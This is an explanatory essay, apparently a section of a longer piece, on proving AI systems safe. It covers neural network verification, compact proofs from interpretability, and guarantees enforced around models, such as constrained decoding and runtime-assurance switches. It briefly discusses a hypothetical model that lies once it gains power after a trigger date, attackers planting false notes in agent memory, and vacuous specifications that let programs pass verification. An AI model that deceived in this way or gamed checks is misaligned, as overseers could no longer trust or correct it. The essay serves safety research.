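Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, rule 110 is the only one of the 256 rules known to be irreducible, in a looser sense than Zwirn and Delahaye's. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so some questions about its long-term behaviour are undecidable. Its simplest coarse description captures little more than the fact that the rule never produces the pattern white-black-white-black-white, though the starting row may contain it. Five new cells depend on seven old ones, so checking 128 patterns proves this for every starting row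 and every later step. This is a hard guarantee about a system with undecidable behaviour, though probably not a useful one.

In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied an automaton with 14 colours that can imitate every other automaton. Its inventors had left part of its rule unspecified. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps in a simple way, they found a coarse version with four colours that tracks three kinds of lasting structure and never changes. The locations of these structures are therefore clear from the start, whatever happens in between.

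Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, object that it is undecidable whether coarse predictions will keep working for all starting rows and any number of steps. This is a fair objection to a pattern that has only been observed for a while, but it doesn't apply to an exact coarse rule. With blocks of three cells, each coarse prediction depends on nine cells, so checking all 512 patterns of those cells shows whether the rule holds for all rows and all times.

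Finding the right coarse rule is the hard part. There are 2^(2^N) ways to assign black or white to each possible block of N cells, or about 3.4 × 10^38 for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, devised a much faster search that covered all of these on a laptop. They still found no coarse-graining for the 16 remaining rules, and they know of no way to prove that none exists.

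Neural networks are harder to prove things about than cellular automata, for two reasons. An automaton applies the same small rule to every cell, so checking a few hundred patterns covers the whole row, while a network has different weights everywhere. Israeli and Goldenfeld could also accept any regularity they found, whereas people who want a safe AI system need to prove that it has a particular property, which it may not have.

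### More prompts than anyone can test

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that no amount of testing can show that a language model is safe. He compares a model that has learned to tell people the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every test before that moment gives the same result for both. The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later date or any other untested condition. Researchers can't safely give a model control over a country's infrastructure to see what it does, so they have to extrapolate from simulations.

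The number of possible prompts makes this worse. Arvan calls it infinite for all practical purposes. If we only consider prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are

100,000^1000 = (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000

of them. A computer that tested a billion billion prompts per second for the entire age of the universe would get through about 4 × 10^35. Sampling doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can draw cases from a situation that has never occurred.

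This argument is sound for testing, but the number of cases does not prevent a proof. Worden accepts that a calculator can be proved right for all of the infinitely many pairs of whole numbers. The check of 128 patterns for rule 110 covers infinitely many starting rows. Researchers have also proved properties of neural networks for whole ranges of inputs, mostly for networks far smaller than a chatbot.

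Arvan believes that his argument also defeats research on the inner workings of models, since all such evidence comes from a tiny subset of the situations a model could face. That is true of evidence from watching which parts of a network become active while it answers certain questions, but the weights are the same in every situation and fully determine the network's response to each input. Studying them is like inspecting the pin above bin 1 instead of counting balls. If an ordinary program started giving false answers on a certain date, a programmer could find the line of code that checks the date. Nobody knows how to reliably find the equivalent in a large network, but Arvan's two functions don't show that nobody ever will.

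His example poses a greater problem for the specification. To prove that a model will never lie after gaining power, we would first have to define lying and gaining power precisely enough for a proof.

### Predicting a smarter system

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, bases his argument on intelligence instead of complexity. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any human, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. This contradicts the definition, so he concludes that no person can predict such a system's decisions. He adds that this already happens in narrow fields. The developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could predict only that it would try to win, not which move it would make next.

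The first step of this proof is doubtful. With enough time and paper, a person could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and arrive at all its moves without getting any better at chess. Even if we accept the proof, it shows only that nobody can foresee all of a superintelligence's decisions. Yampolskiy agrees that people can still forecast better than chance, but concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. That would follow only if safety required foreseeing every decision.

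Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already answered this kind of argument in 2008. Anyone who could foresee all of a chess master's moves could play as well as the master. An ordinary player can't foresee them, but can still be very confident of losing to the master. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's description of this as "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

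The ordinary player can be confident that the master will win, but can't prove it. That confidence rests on the master's past results and on the assumption that the master wants to win, and masters sometimes blunder. This kind of prediction also helps only if we know what the system is trying to achieve, and Yampolskiy points out that for most real tasks even the goal may not be known precisely. If we are unsure what a powerful system's goal is, being sure that the system will reach it gives us little reason to feel safe.

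Chess does offer some hard guarantees about players of any strength. A player who has only a king and a bishop can never checkmate a lone king, because no arrangement of those three pieces is a checkmate. Yampolskiy quotes a similar claim about chemistry, that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The claim about lead depends on our knowledge of physics being correct, while the one about the bishop depends only on the rules of chess. Neither depends on how the player or agent thinks, so we don't need to predict its decisions.

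## The case that properties of a neural network can be proved

A neural network with frozen weights is a fixed formula, so mathematicians can prove things about it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that this gives AI researchers an advantage over physicists, whose mathematical models may not fit the material objects they study. A network is itself mathematics and code, so he concludes that predictions about networks fail mostly because networks are hard to understand.

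People who take this view look for hard guarantees like the bound on the fish pond, and they use a computer to prove them. The value of this approach depends on how large a network it can handle and how useful the proved property is.

### Proving a bound on a network with two units

The method is easiest to follow on a network with one input and two units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

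ReLU is the usual name for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. There are infinitely many possible values of x, so no test can try them all. Interval propagation covers them by passing the whole range through the network at once:

- x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
- −x also lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1.
- y is the sum of the two, so it lies between 0 and 2.

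This proves that y never exceeds 2, but the bound is loose. For y to reach 2, both units would have to output 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. Interval propagation can't exclude this case because it treats the two units as unrelated.

Splitting the input range at x = 0 gives the exact range of y. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0, so y equals x and lies between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0, so y equals −x and also lies between 0 and 1. These two cases cover every input, so y always lies between 0 and 1.

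Loose intervals get worse with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example in which one layer computes the sum and the difference of two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the next layer adds these results together. The answer is twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2, but interval propagation gives −4 to 4. If the range doubled like this at each of 50 layers, it would be about 10^15 times too wide. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for parts of their test networks, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

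Modern verifiers therefore work with straight lines. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, and we get the exact upper bound without splitting anything. A widely used method called CROWN carries such lines through every layer and expresses them in terms of the original input, which preserves the relationships between the units' values.

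In deeper networks the lines are often too loose, so the verifier also has to split units into cases. Each unit is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs 0), so n units can have up to 2^n combinations. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers avoid checking most of them with a search called branch and bound. They split one unit into its two cases, compute bounds for each case, and split further only where the bounds don't yet prove the property. If the bounds prove it once the verifier has fixed ten of the 300 units, the verifier can skip the 2^290 combinations of the others. A unit whose input can't change sign doesn't need to be split. Some combinations are also impossible, such as both units in the example being on. A verifier called NeuralSAT records these combinations and skips every case that contains them.

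A method that computes bounds without splitting may return "unknown", while branch and bound always reaches a definite result with enough time. Neither returns "proved" for a false property unless its implementation has a bug.

### Why some networks are hard to verify

No fast method is likely to work for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of questions for which a proposed solution is quick to check. In verification, a proposed solution is an input that may break the property, and running the network on it once shows whether it does. NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every question in the class. As with PSPACE-complete questions, most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

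The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A simplified version of the network needs two kinds of parts:

- For the clause above, it computes ReLU(c − a − b). This equals 1 if c is true and both a and b are false, which is the only way to break the clause. For all other choices of 0 and 1 it equals 0.
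- For each variable x, it computes x − ReLU(2x − 1). This equals 0 if x is 0 or 1, and is positive for anything in between.

The network adds up all these parts. Even if the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the total is 0 only when they are 0s and 1s that solve the puzzle. Proving that the total is always positive therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a yearly contest between verifiers that included 100 networks built on this principle. The puzzles had up to 100 variables, which allows about 10^30 combinations of values. Four of the thirteen tools settled all 100 networks. NP-completeness describes the hardest networks of each size, and many others are much easier.

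Until October 2026, people also often argued that the worst networks take exponential time to verify. The argument relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than 0. The network above has only a few units for each variable and clause, so a hard puzzle gives a network that is about equally hard to verify. On October 26, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the conjecture, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, where o(n) is an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

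Verification is still NP-complete and probably has no method that is fast in every case, but the main reason for thinking that the worst cases must take exponential time no longer holds. In June, Vorobyov and Ilyushin gave what was then the standard view, that a verifier that always reaches an answer has to use a search that is exponential in the worst case. That is now only a description of existing tools.

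The refutation doesn't by itself make verifiers faster. A subexponential method can still be too slow to use. For example, a method that takes 2^√n steps would need 2^100 steps for a puzzle with 10,000 variables. Translating a real network into 3-SAT also adds variables for the digits of every multiplication, so a better method for 3-SAT might still be slower than splitting the units directly.

### What verifiers have proved

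The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each of its 45 networks takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. The system issues the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks in 2017. One property is that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. A proof of this covers every such encounter within the stated ranges, including those that nobody has flown or simulated.

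Checking some properties on all 45 networks and others on only one gives 186 questions. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. According to Ladner and colleagues, three tools settled all 186 questions in 2026 with a limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. For 47 of the 186 questions, the property was false, and the tools produced inputs that violate it.

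The 2026 contest had eleven teams, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the contest, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108. The table shows the winner's results on six of the 24 sets of questions.

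| Networks | Weights in each network | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
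| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The difference has little to do with the number of weights. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger vision transformer, yet the winner proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most units firmly on or off. The questions about the vision transformers let all 3,072 colour values in a picture change, and the people who set the questions had removed any that a simple method could answer. The contest also included image generators, some of them transformers, with up to 68 million weights. The winner settled 20 of 21 questions about these generators, but only five input numbers could vary.

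Most of the questions about images concern pictures close to a given one. For the vision transformers, the property to be proved is that the network's answer stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 of the full range. If each of the 3,072 values can go up by one step of that size, down by one step or stay the same, there are about 10^1465 possible pictures. A proof covers all of them, but it doesn't apply to a new photograph.

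The sentence classifiers are the closest of these to a chatbot. They are small filters that detect, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns the sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier draws a box around the numbers for several paraphrases, then tries to prove that the filter is right everywhere in the box. For 61% of the boxes, it found a point where the filter is wrong, though that point may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs for the remaining boxes cover only the filter, and they don't apply to a new paraphrase that falls outside the box.

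Developers can make verification easier by training for it. Kaulen contributed questions about six image classifiers he had trained this way. One of them gets 83.5% of its test pictures right. For 66.0% of the pictures, a verifier proved that the answer stays right when colour values change by up to 2/255. For a classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the two figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of the same pictures right, so training for verification lowers accuracy considerably.

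Verifiers are also programs, and they make mistakes. On the vision transformer questions, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, 77 more than the contest's winner. This may be a real advance, but the people who set the questions had removed those with known counterexamples, so the set was unlikely to expose a tool that wrongly reports proofs. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest, and even the winner gave one, on a set of questions designed to catch such errors. Appel's proof about SHA-256 passed a separate proof checker. The contest doesn't yet require tools to output proofs that another program can check, though its organisers name this as a longer-term goal.

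### Transformers and language models

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than the other networks in the table because of a component called an attention head. For each token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, and compares it with a list for every token up to that point, called a key. Leaving out some constants, it computes

score of token j = query · key j,

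turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of a third set of lists, called values. The query and the keys both depend on the input, so the head multiplies two quantities that can vary. A ReLU layer only multiplies varying quantities by fixed weights.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that attention is hard because of this multiplication. If the numbers for each token can vary within their own ranges, finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard (at least as hard as an NP-complete question) even with two tokens. A computer can find the exact worst case efficiently if the query is fixed, or if the only possible changes are replacements from a given list of tokens, which is closer to how people vary a prompt.

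Ataei also developed a bound for the hard case and computed it for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million weights. The bound is usually 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN's, and halving the permitted change cuts the bound's error to about a quarter. These are proofs about a trained language model, but each covers only a single head and small changes to its input, so they don't limit what GPT-2 writes.

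To prove a property of a whole model, a verifier has to carry its bounds from one layer to the next. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives rules for doing this in BERT-tiny, a transformer with about 4 million weights, and in models of GPT-2's size. The results depend heavily on the shape of the set of inputs. In the first layer of BERT-tiny, the usual ball of small changes was too crude to distinguish two attention heads, but a shape fitted to actual paraphrases did distinguish them.

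Nguyen writes that neural networks have "millions if not trillions" of weights. A model with a trillion weights is about 8,000 times the size of GPT-2 small and more than 13 million times the size of the vision transformers in the contest. The proofs about networks of this kind also cover only small changes around a known input or the behaviour of one component, while the users of a chatbot can type anything.

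### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Branch and bound treats the weights as given and searches. Another way to prove something about a network starts with mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what algorithm the network has learned.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove how accurate small neural networks are. They trained single-layer transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but this proof is as long as it could be.

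The weights implement a simple mechanism in which the attention head gives more attention to larger numbers, and the rest of the model copies the number with the most attention to the output. A proof that uses this mechanism can skip most of the inputs. For each possible largest number, it only has to find the other numbers that draw the most attention away from it and show that the model still gives the right answer. This reduces the work from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³, and it proves a minimum for the share of inputs that the model gets right.

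Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations closer to what the model does gave tighter bounds. This suggests that proof length can be used to measure understanding. If an explanation doesn't shorten the proof, it has probably missed how the model works.

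The main obstacle was "structureless noise", small irregularities that training leaves in the weights, with no pattern or explanation. A short proof can't examine each one, so it has to assume that they all do as much harm as possible. Suppose a calculation contains 1,000 such errors, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to about 0.3, but the proof has to allow for 10. Larger models have more layers over which these allowances can accumulate.

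Later work extended the method to other small models. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Explanations from earlier research were not good enough to yield a useful bound. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, examined models that add numbers as on a clock face. They found that the ReLU units together approximate the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one strip. This explanation treats the layer as one calculation, without splitting its units.

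The researchers knew a short mathematical description of each of these tasks beforehand. It is unclear how much of a language model's behavior has such a description.

### Turning a network into code

If trained networks are too messy for proofs, we could extract what they have learned and discard the networks. Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed this in *Provably safe systems* (2023). An AI would discover useful algorithms and knowledge through ordinary training, then rewrite them as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. A computer would check the proof before running the code.

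Tegmark and Omohundro agree with Worden that large networks are hard to reason about, and they expect that most of the systems people finally use won't be neural networks. An AI might cheat when it writes the code and the proof, but they argue that people can rely on the proof without trusting the AI, as long as the proof checker works. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, and a complete checker for the proof language MetaMath takes only 300 lines of Python.

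Their expectation that AI would become good at finding proofs has held up well. They report that in 2022 the best system could prove 82.6% of a collection of known MetaMath theorems. In 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof that a computer could check.

There is less evidence that anyone can extract the algorithms. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, built a system that automatically turns small trained networks into Python programs. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, worked with a larger model, the size of GPT-2, on the task of choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation.

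Somani first made the model easier to analyse by replacing some of its smooth functions with ones made of straight pieces and removing the steps that rescale numbers between layers. These changes hardly affected how well it predicted text. He then replaced attention heads with short programs that select earlier tokens based on what they are and where they appear. For this task, this left a path with three connections, from the input through one ordinary layer and one program to the output. A computer proved in about 67 seconds that this path chooses the right mark for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and still does so if each of the numbers just before the output changes by up to 0.01.

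Running the 1,280 prompts would have shown that the choices are right. The proof also shows that they stay right under infinitely many small changes inside the model. It doesn't cover other prompts, and Somani reports one outside the list on which the property fails. It applies only to the rebuilt model, because his attempts to find an equally exact short path in the existing model failed.

Two of Somani's other results suggest that the method won't scale easily. Choosing the right closing bracket is essentially the same task with different symbols, but an exact answer required all 144 attention heads. In a much smaller model, ordinary retraining after he had installed a program restored the right behaviour by a route that bypassed the program. The model barely used the program, so inspecting it would have explained little about how the model worked. He prevented new bypasses in the larger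 model by freezing every weight outside the programs.

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal is less demanding than verifying a network in one respect. The proof is about the extracted code, so the code doesn't have to match the network everywhere. But it has to be good enough to replace the network. A programmer could write the rule for quotation marks in a few minutes, but nobody has matched a network at recognising cats with hand-written rules. If a language model has mostly learned millions of small regularities, a program containing them all might be as hard to reason about as the weights.

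Even a very long program can have provable properties, as long as somebody can state them. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications with help from AI, and they suggest starting with goals that are easier to define than "don't drive humanity extinct". One example is that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. A proof of that would be about the computer's ordinary software, so it would hold whatever an AI trying to get in had learned.

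## The case for guaranteeing limits around the network

A lid over the left end bin of a pachinko machine keeps the bin empty, and nobody has to know where any ball will go. Engineers can similarly surround a neural network with a simple mechanism that limits what its outputs can cause. They don't have to change the network or prove anything about its weights, and the proof that the limit holds covers every output the network could produce.

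### The dispute over pinball

Heninger infers a limit on skill from how quickly errors grow between the disks of his pinball table. He argues that doing consistently well requires a plan, and a plan requires predictions, so chaos limits what any intelligence can achieve. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares pinball with other games. Almost everyone learns to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, and computers have beaten the best humans at chess since 1997, but neither a human nor a machine can plan a pinball shot that bounces more than a few times before it returns. The same argument counts against stories in which an AI slightly changes a visitor's tone of voice to start a long chain of events that ends in catastrophe, because chaos would ruin the plan somewhere along the chain.

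Gwern Branwen, a writer on statistics and technology, replied that predicting a ball and controlling it are different skills. Heninger's calculation doesn't include a player. Real players act while the ball is moving, and experts use the flippers to keep it out of the chaotic part of the table. Heninger describes this technique in the essay on the AI Impacts blog as evidence that players do badly wherever the motion is chaotic, while Gwern thinks it shows that they don't need to do well there. Fast reactions can also make up for poor predictions. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fast control systems hold it in place. An upside-down pendulum stays up without any measurements if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

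Heninger's calculation sets a limit on plans that have to work without correction, such as the one with the visitor. Gwern's examples show that the limit doesn't apply to someone who can intervene along the way.

The same arithmetic determines how often the ball has to be corrected. Suppose the error in its position grows fivefold at each collision, and a camera and a fast motor can bring the error back to 0.1 mm. Without another correction, the error is 0.5 mm after one collision, 2.5 mm after two and 12.5 mm after three. To keep it below 1 cm, the motor has to correct the ball at least every second collision, and it can keep doing so for as long as the equipment works. Ganguly's formula for how long a forecast stays useful gives the longest possible wait between corrections.

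Control of this kind therefore works only if people or machines can observe the system accurately and correct it in time, with enough force. These conditions can be hard to meet. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their interventions daily as new errors grow. A wall works without observations or timely corrections, so it is the better choice where one is possible.

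A limit only works against the routes it covers. In Gwern's reply, a person who really needed a high score could steer the ball with a magnet, open the back of the machine with a credit card, or glue a false number over the display.

### Removing forbidden tokens

With a language model, the simplest place for a limit is between the network and the draw of the next token. Software that uses a model's answers often needs them in a strict format, such as a form with named fields. The rules of the format are called a grammar, and constrained decoding enforces them in four steps:

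1. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. A separate program, which keeps track of the text so far, works out which tokens could still lead to a complete text that obeys the grammar.
3. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. The sampling step draws a token from those that remain.

Suppose a form field records whether a customer has paid and allows only "true" or "false". The network assigns a probability of 70% to "probably", 18% to "true", 6% to "false", and 6% to all other tokens combined. After the program removes the forbidden tokens, "true" has a probability of 18/24 = 75% and "false" has 25%.

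Every finished text is guaranteed to obey the grammar, for all prompts, weights and random seeds. The proof starts from the fact that some valid text is possible before any token is chosen. Each token the program permits keeps a valid text possible, and the program permits the token that ends the text only when the text is complete. The guarantee covers only finished texts because a limit on length can cut a text off before its last bracket.

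A correctly formatted output can still be false. If the customer hasn't paid and the model answers "true", the grammar allows it. An attacker who writes part of the prompt can't break the format but may well be able to change the answer.

Constrained decoding can also make answers worse. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, but only 1% of its continuations after A obey the grammar, while all of those after B do. If the model wrote freely and we discarded the invalid answers, about 92% of the rest would start with B (0.1 out of 0.109). Constrained decoding still starts with A 90% of the time, because A can lead to valid text, and then forces the model into a continuation it would otherwise almost never write.

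### Moving an answer into the permitted range

Many networks output quantities, such as the angle of a rudder, instead of words. Developers often penalise forbidden outputs during training, but *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) points out that a penalty doesn't guarantee that the trained network will avoid them. A projection layer, placed after the network's last ordinary layer, provides this guarantee by moving any forbidden output to a permitted one.

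*HardNet* (2024) builds such layers. In the simplest case, an output z is permitted if

a · z ≤ b,

where a is a list of numbers, b is a single number, and both may depend on the input. The layer leaves permitted outputs alone. It replaces a forbidden z with the nearest permitted point,

z − a × (a · z − b)/(a · a).

In an example from *HardNet*, a network has two outputs, and for a certain input the first must be at least as large as the second. Written as a · z ≤ b, this limit has a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. The network outputs z = (3, 5), so a · z = 2, which is over the limit by 2. Since a · a is also 2, the layer subtracts a once and returns (4, 4), which is exactly at the limit.

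Every output satisfies the inequality whatever the weights are, unless a consists only of zeros, in which case the formula divides by zero. Engineers can use this guarantee to simplify other proofs. To show that a controlled machine settles down safely, they often look for a function V that always decreases as the machine moves. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* explains that once a projection layer enforces this decrease, engineers only have to check that the slope of V isn't zero.

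*HardNet* also gives a formula for several such inequalities at once. *HardNet++* (2026) handles curved limits, which usually have no simple formula, by correcting the output repeatedly. Under certain conditions, this brings the output as close to the permitted set as the engineer wants. An engineer who can't accept any violation could tighten the limit slightly to absorb the remaining error.

A projection layer can't check whether a permitted answer is correct. If the right output was (9, 2), then (4, 4) is badly wrong even though it obeys the rule.

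### A simple controller that can take over

Checking each output separately isn't enough when danger builds up over time, because a normal braking command can still come too late. Runtime assurance handles such cases. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a complex, unverified controller, a simple fallback controller, and a switch that checks the machine's state at regular intervals and selects which controller to use.

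Consider a cart that a neural network drives along a track towards a wall. Its speed is v, its motor can accelerate it by at most u = 2 m/s², and its brakes slow it by w = 5 m/s². The switch runs every t = 0.1 seconds. Each time, it assumes that the network will accelerate as hard as possible until the next check and that the brakes will then come on. The cart would need a distance of

v × t + ½ × u × t² + (v + u × t)²/(2w)

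to stop. At 10 m/s this is 1 + 0.01 + 10.4, or about 11.4 metres. If more track than that remains, the network keeps control for another tenth of a second. Otherwise the fallback controller brakes.

This guarantees that the cart never hits the wall, whatever the network does. If the switch leaves the network in control, the cart will still have room to stop at the next check, because the formula allows for the worst command the network could give before then. If the switch applies the brakes, the cart stops in the room it has. The proof assumes that the cart starts with enough room, that the measurements are right, that the switch runs on time, and that the motor and brakes perform as stated.

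The limit restricts the network very little here. Braking from 10 m/s takes 10 metres anyway, so the network loses only 1.4 metres of track. If the switch ran once a second, the cart would need 25.4 metres to stop, because slower corrections require more room, as in pinball.

The proof is only about the wall, so the cart could still stop halfway and never deliver anything, or another cart could run into it from behind. The method also needs a safe fallback, and stopping works for a cart but not for a plane in the air.

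Proofs of this kind can also cover AI agents. *PerMIT* (2026) protects an agent's long-term memory, where attackers might plant false notes. Its computer-checked theorem compares two runs that start with the same approved memory but face different attacks. If the transcripts match as the theorem requires, the agent's operations, replies and final protected memory are identical in both runs. This holds for any agent strategy, so nobody needs to know how the model works. The theorem doesn't prevent foolish decisions that the agent would have made without an attack.

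### Can AI write and prove the surrounding software?

The programs that enforce these limits also have to be correct. They are ordinary software, so they can be proved correct, but proofs for large programs used to take years. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* puts the effort at twenty years for seL4, the core of an operating system, and six for the compiler CompCert.

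AI can now do much of this work, and people don't have to trust it or foresee what it will write, because a proof checker is itself a limit around an unpredictable network. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and no human could check it all. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each logical step, and that programmers have written the kernel in several languages so that a bug in one version is unlikely to affect the others.

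The same approach applied to software is called vericoding. The AI receives a formal specification and has to write a program and a proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models in Lean, Rust (with a verifier called Verus), and Dafny, which finds many of the steps of a proof automatically. The models solved 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, counting a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so any single model solved considerably fewer. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested newer models on harder problems from algorithms textbooks, and excluded programs that passed the verifier without following the instructions.

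| Test | Dafny | Rust | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model in each language | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| *AlgoVeri*, Gemini-3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| *AlgoVeri*, GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

The figures for 2026 are lower because the problems are harder. Results on existing tests improved quickly. In 2025, the nine models together solved only a quarter of the 189 Lean tasks in one such test, Verina. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence (2026) announced that its agent Aleph had scored 100% on Verina, though the conditions may have differed.

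Whole projects are harder to verify than single functions because the proofs depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 90 minutes for each of 43 projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications to prove in total. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. Every agent failed to complete the same ten projects. The unproved specifications usually depended on facts about the project as a whole that the agents never discovered.

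With more time and expert help, AI has verified much larger programs. Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal. The proof covers the compiled program, down to individual machine instructions. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). When the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, the system proved in both cases that the copy was insecure.

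Human experts reviewed every specification in the Signal project. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine, and that it assumes some basic cryptographic components are secure. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers concluded that deciding what to prove becomes the hard question once proofs are easy to produce.

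A weak specification can make a proof almost worthless. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification only requires a non-negative result. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. Vempaty and colleagues also rebuilt another team's vericoding system and ran it on simple programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones came with no statement about what the result should be. The verifier had mostly confirmed basic facts, such as that the programs finish. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results rather than the system, which works as its developers intended.

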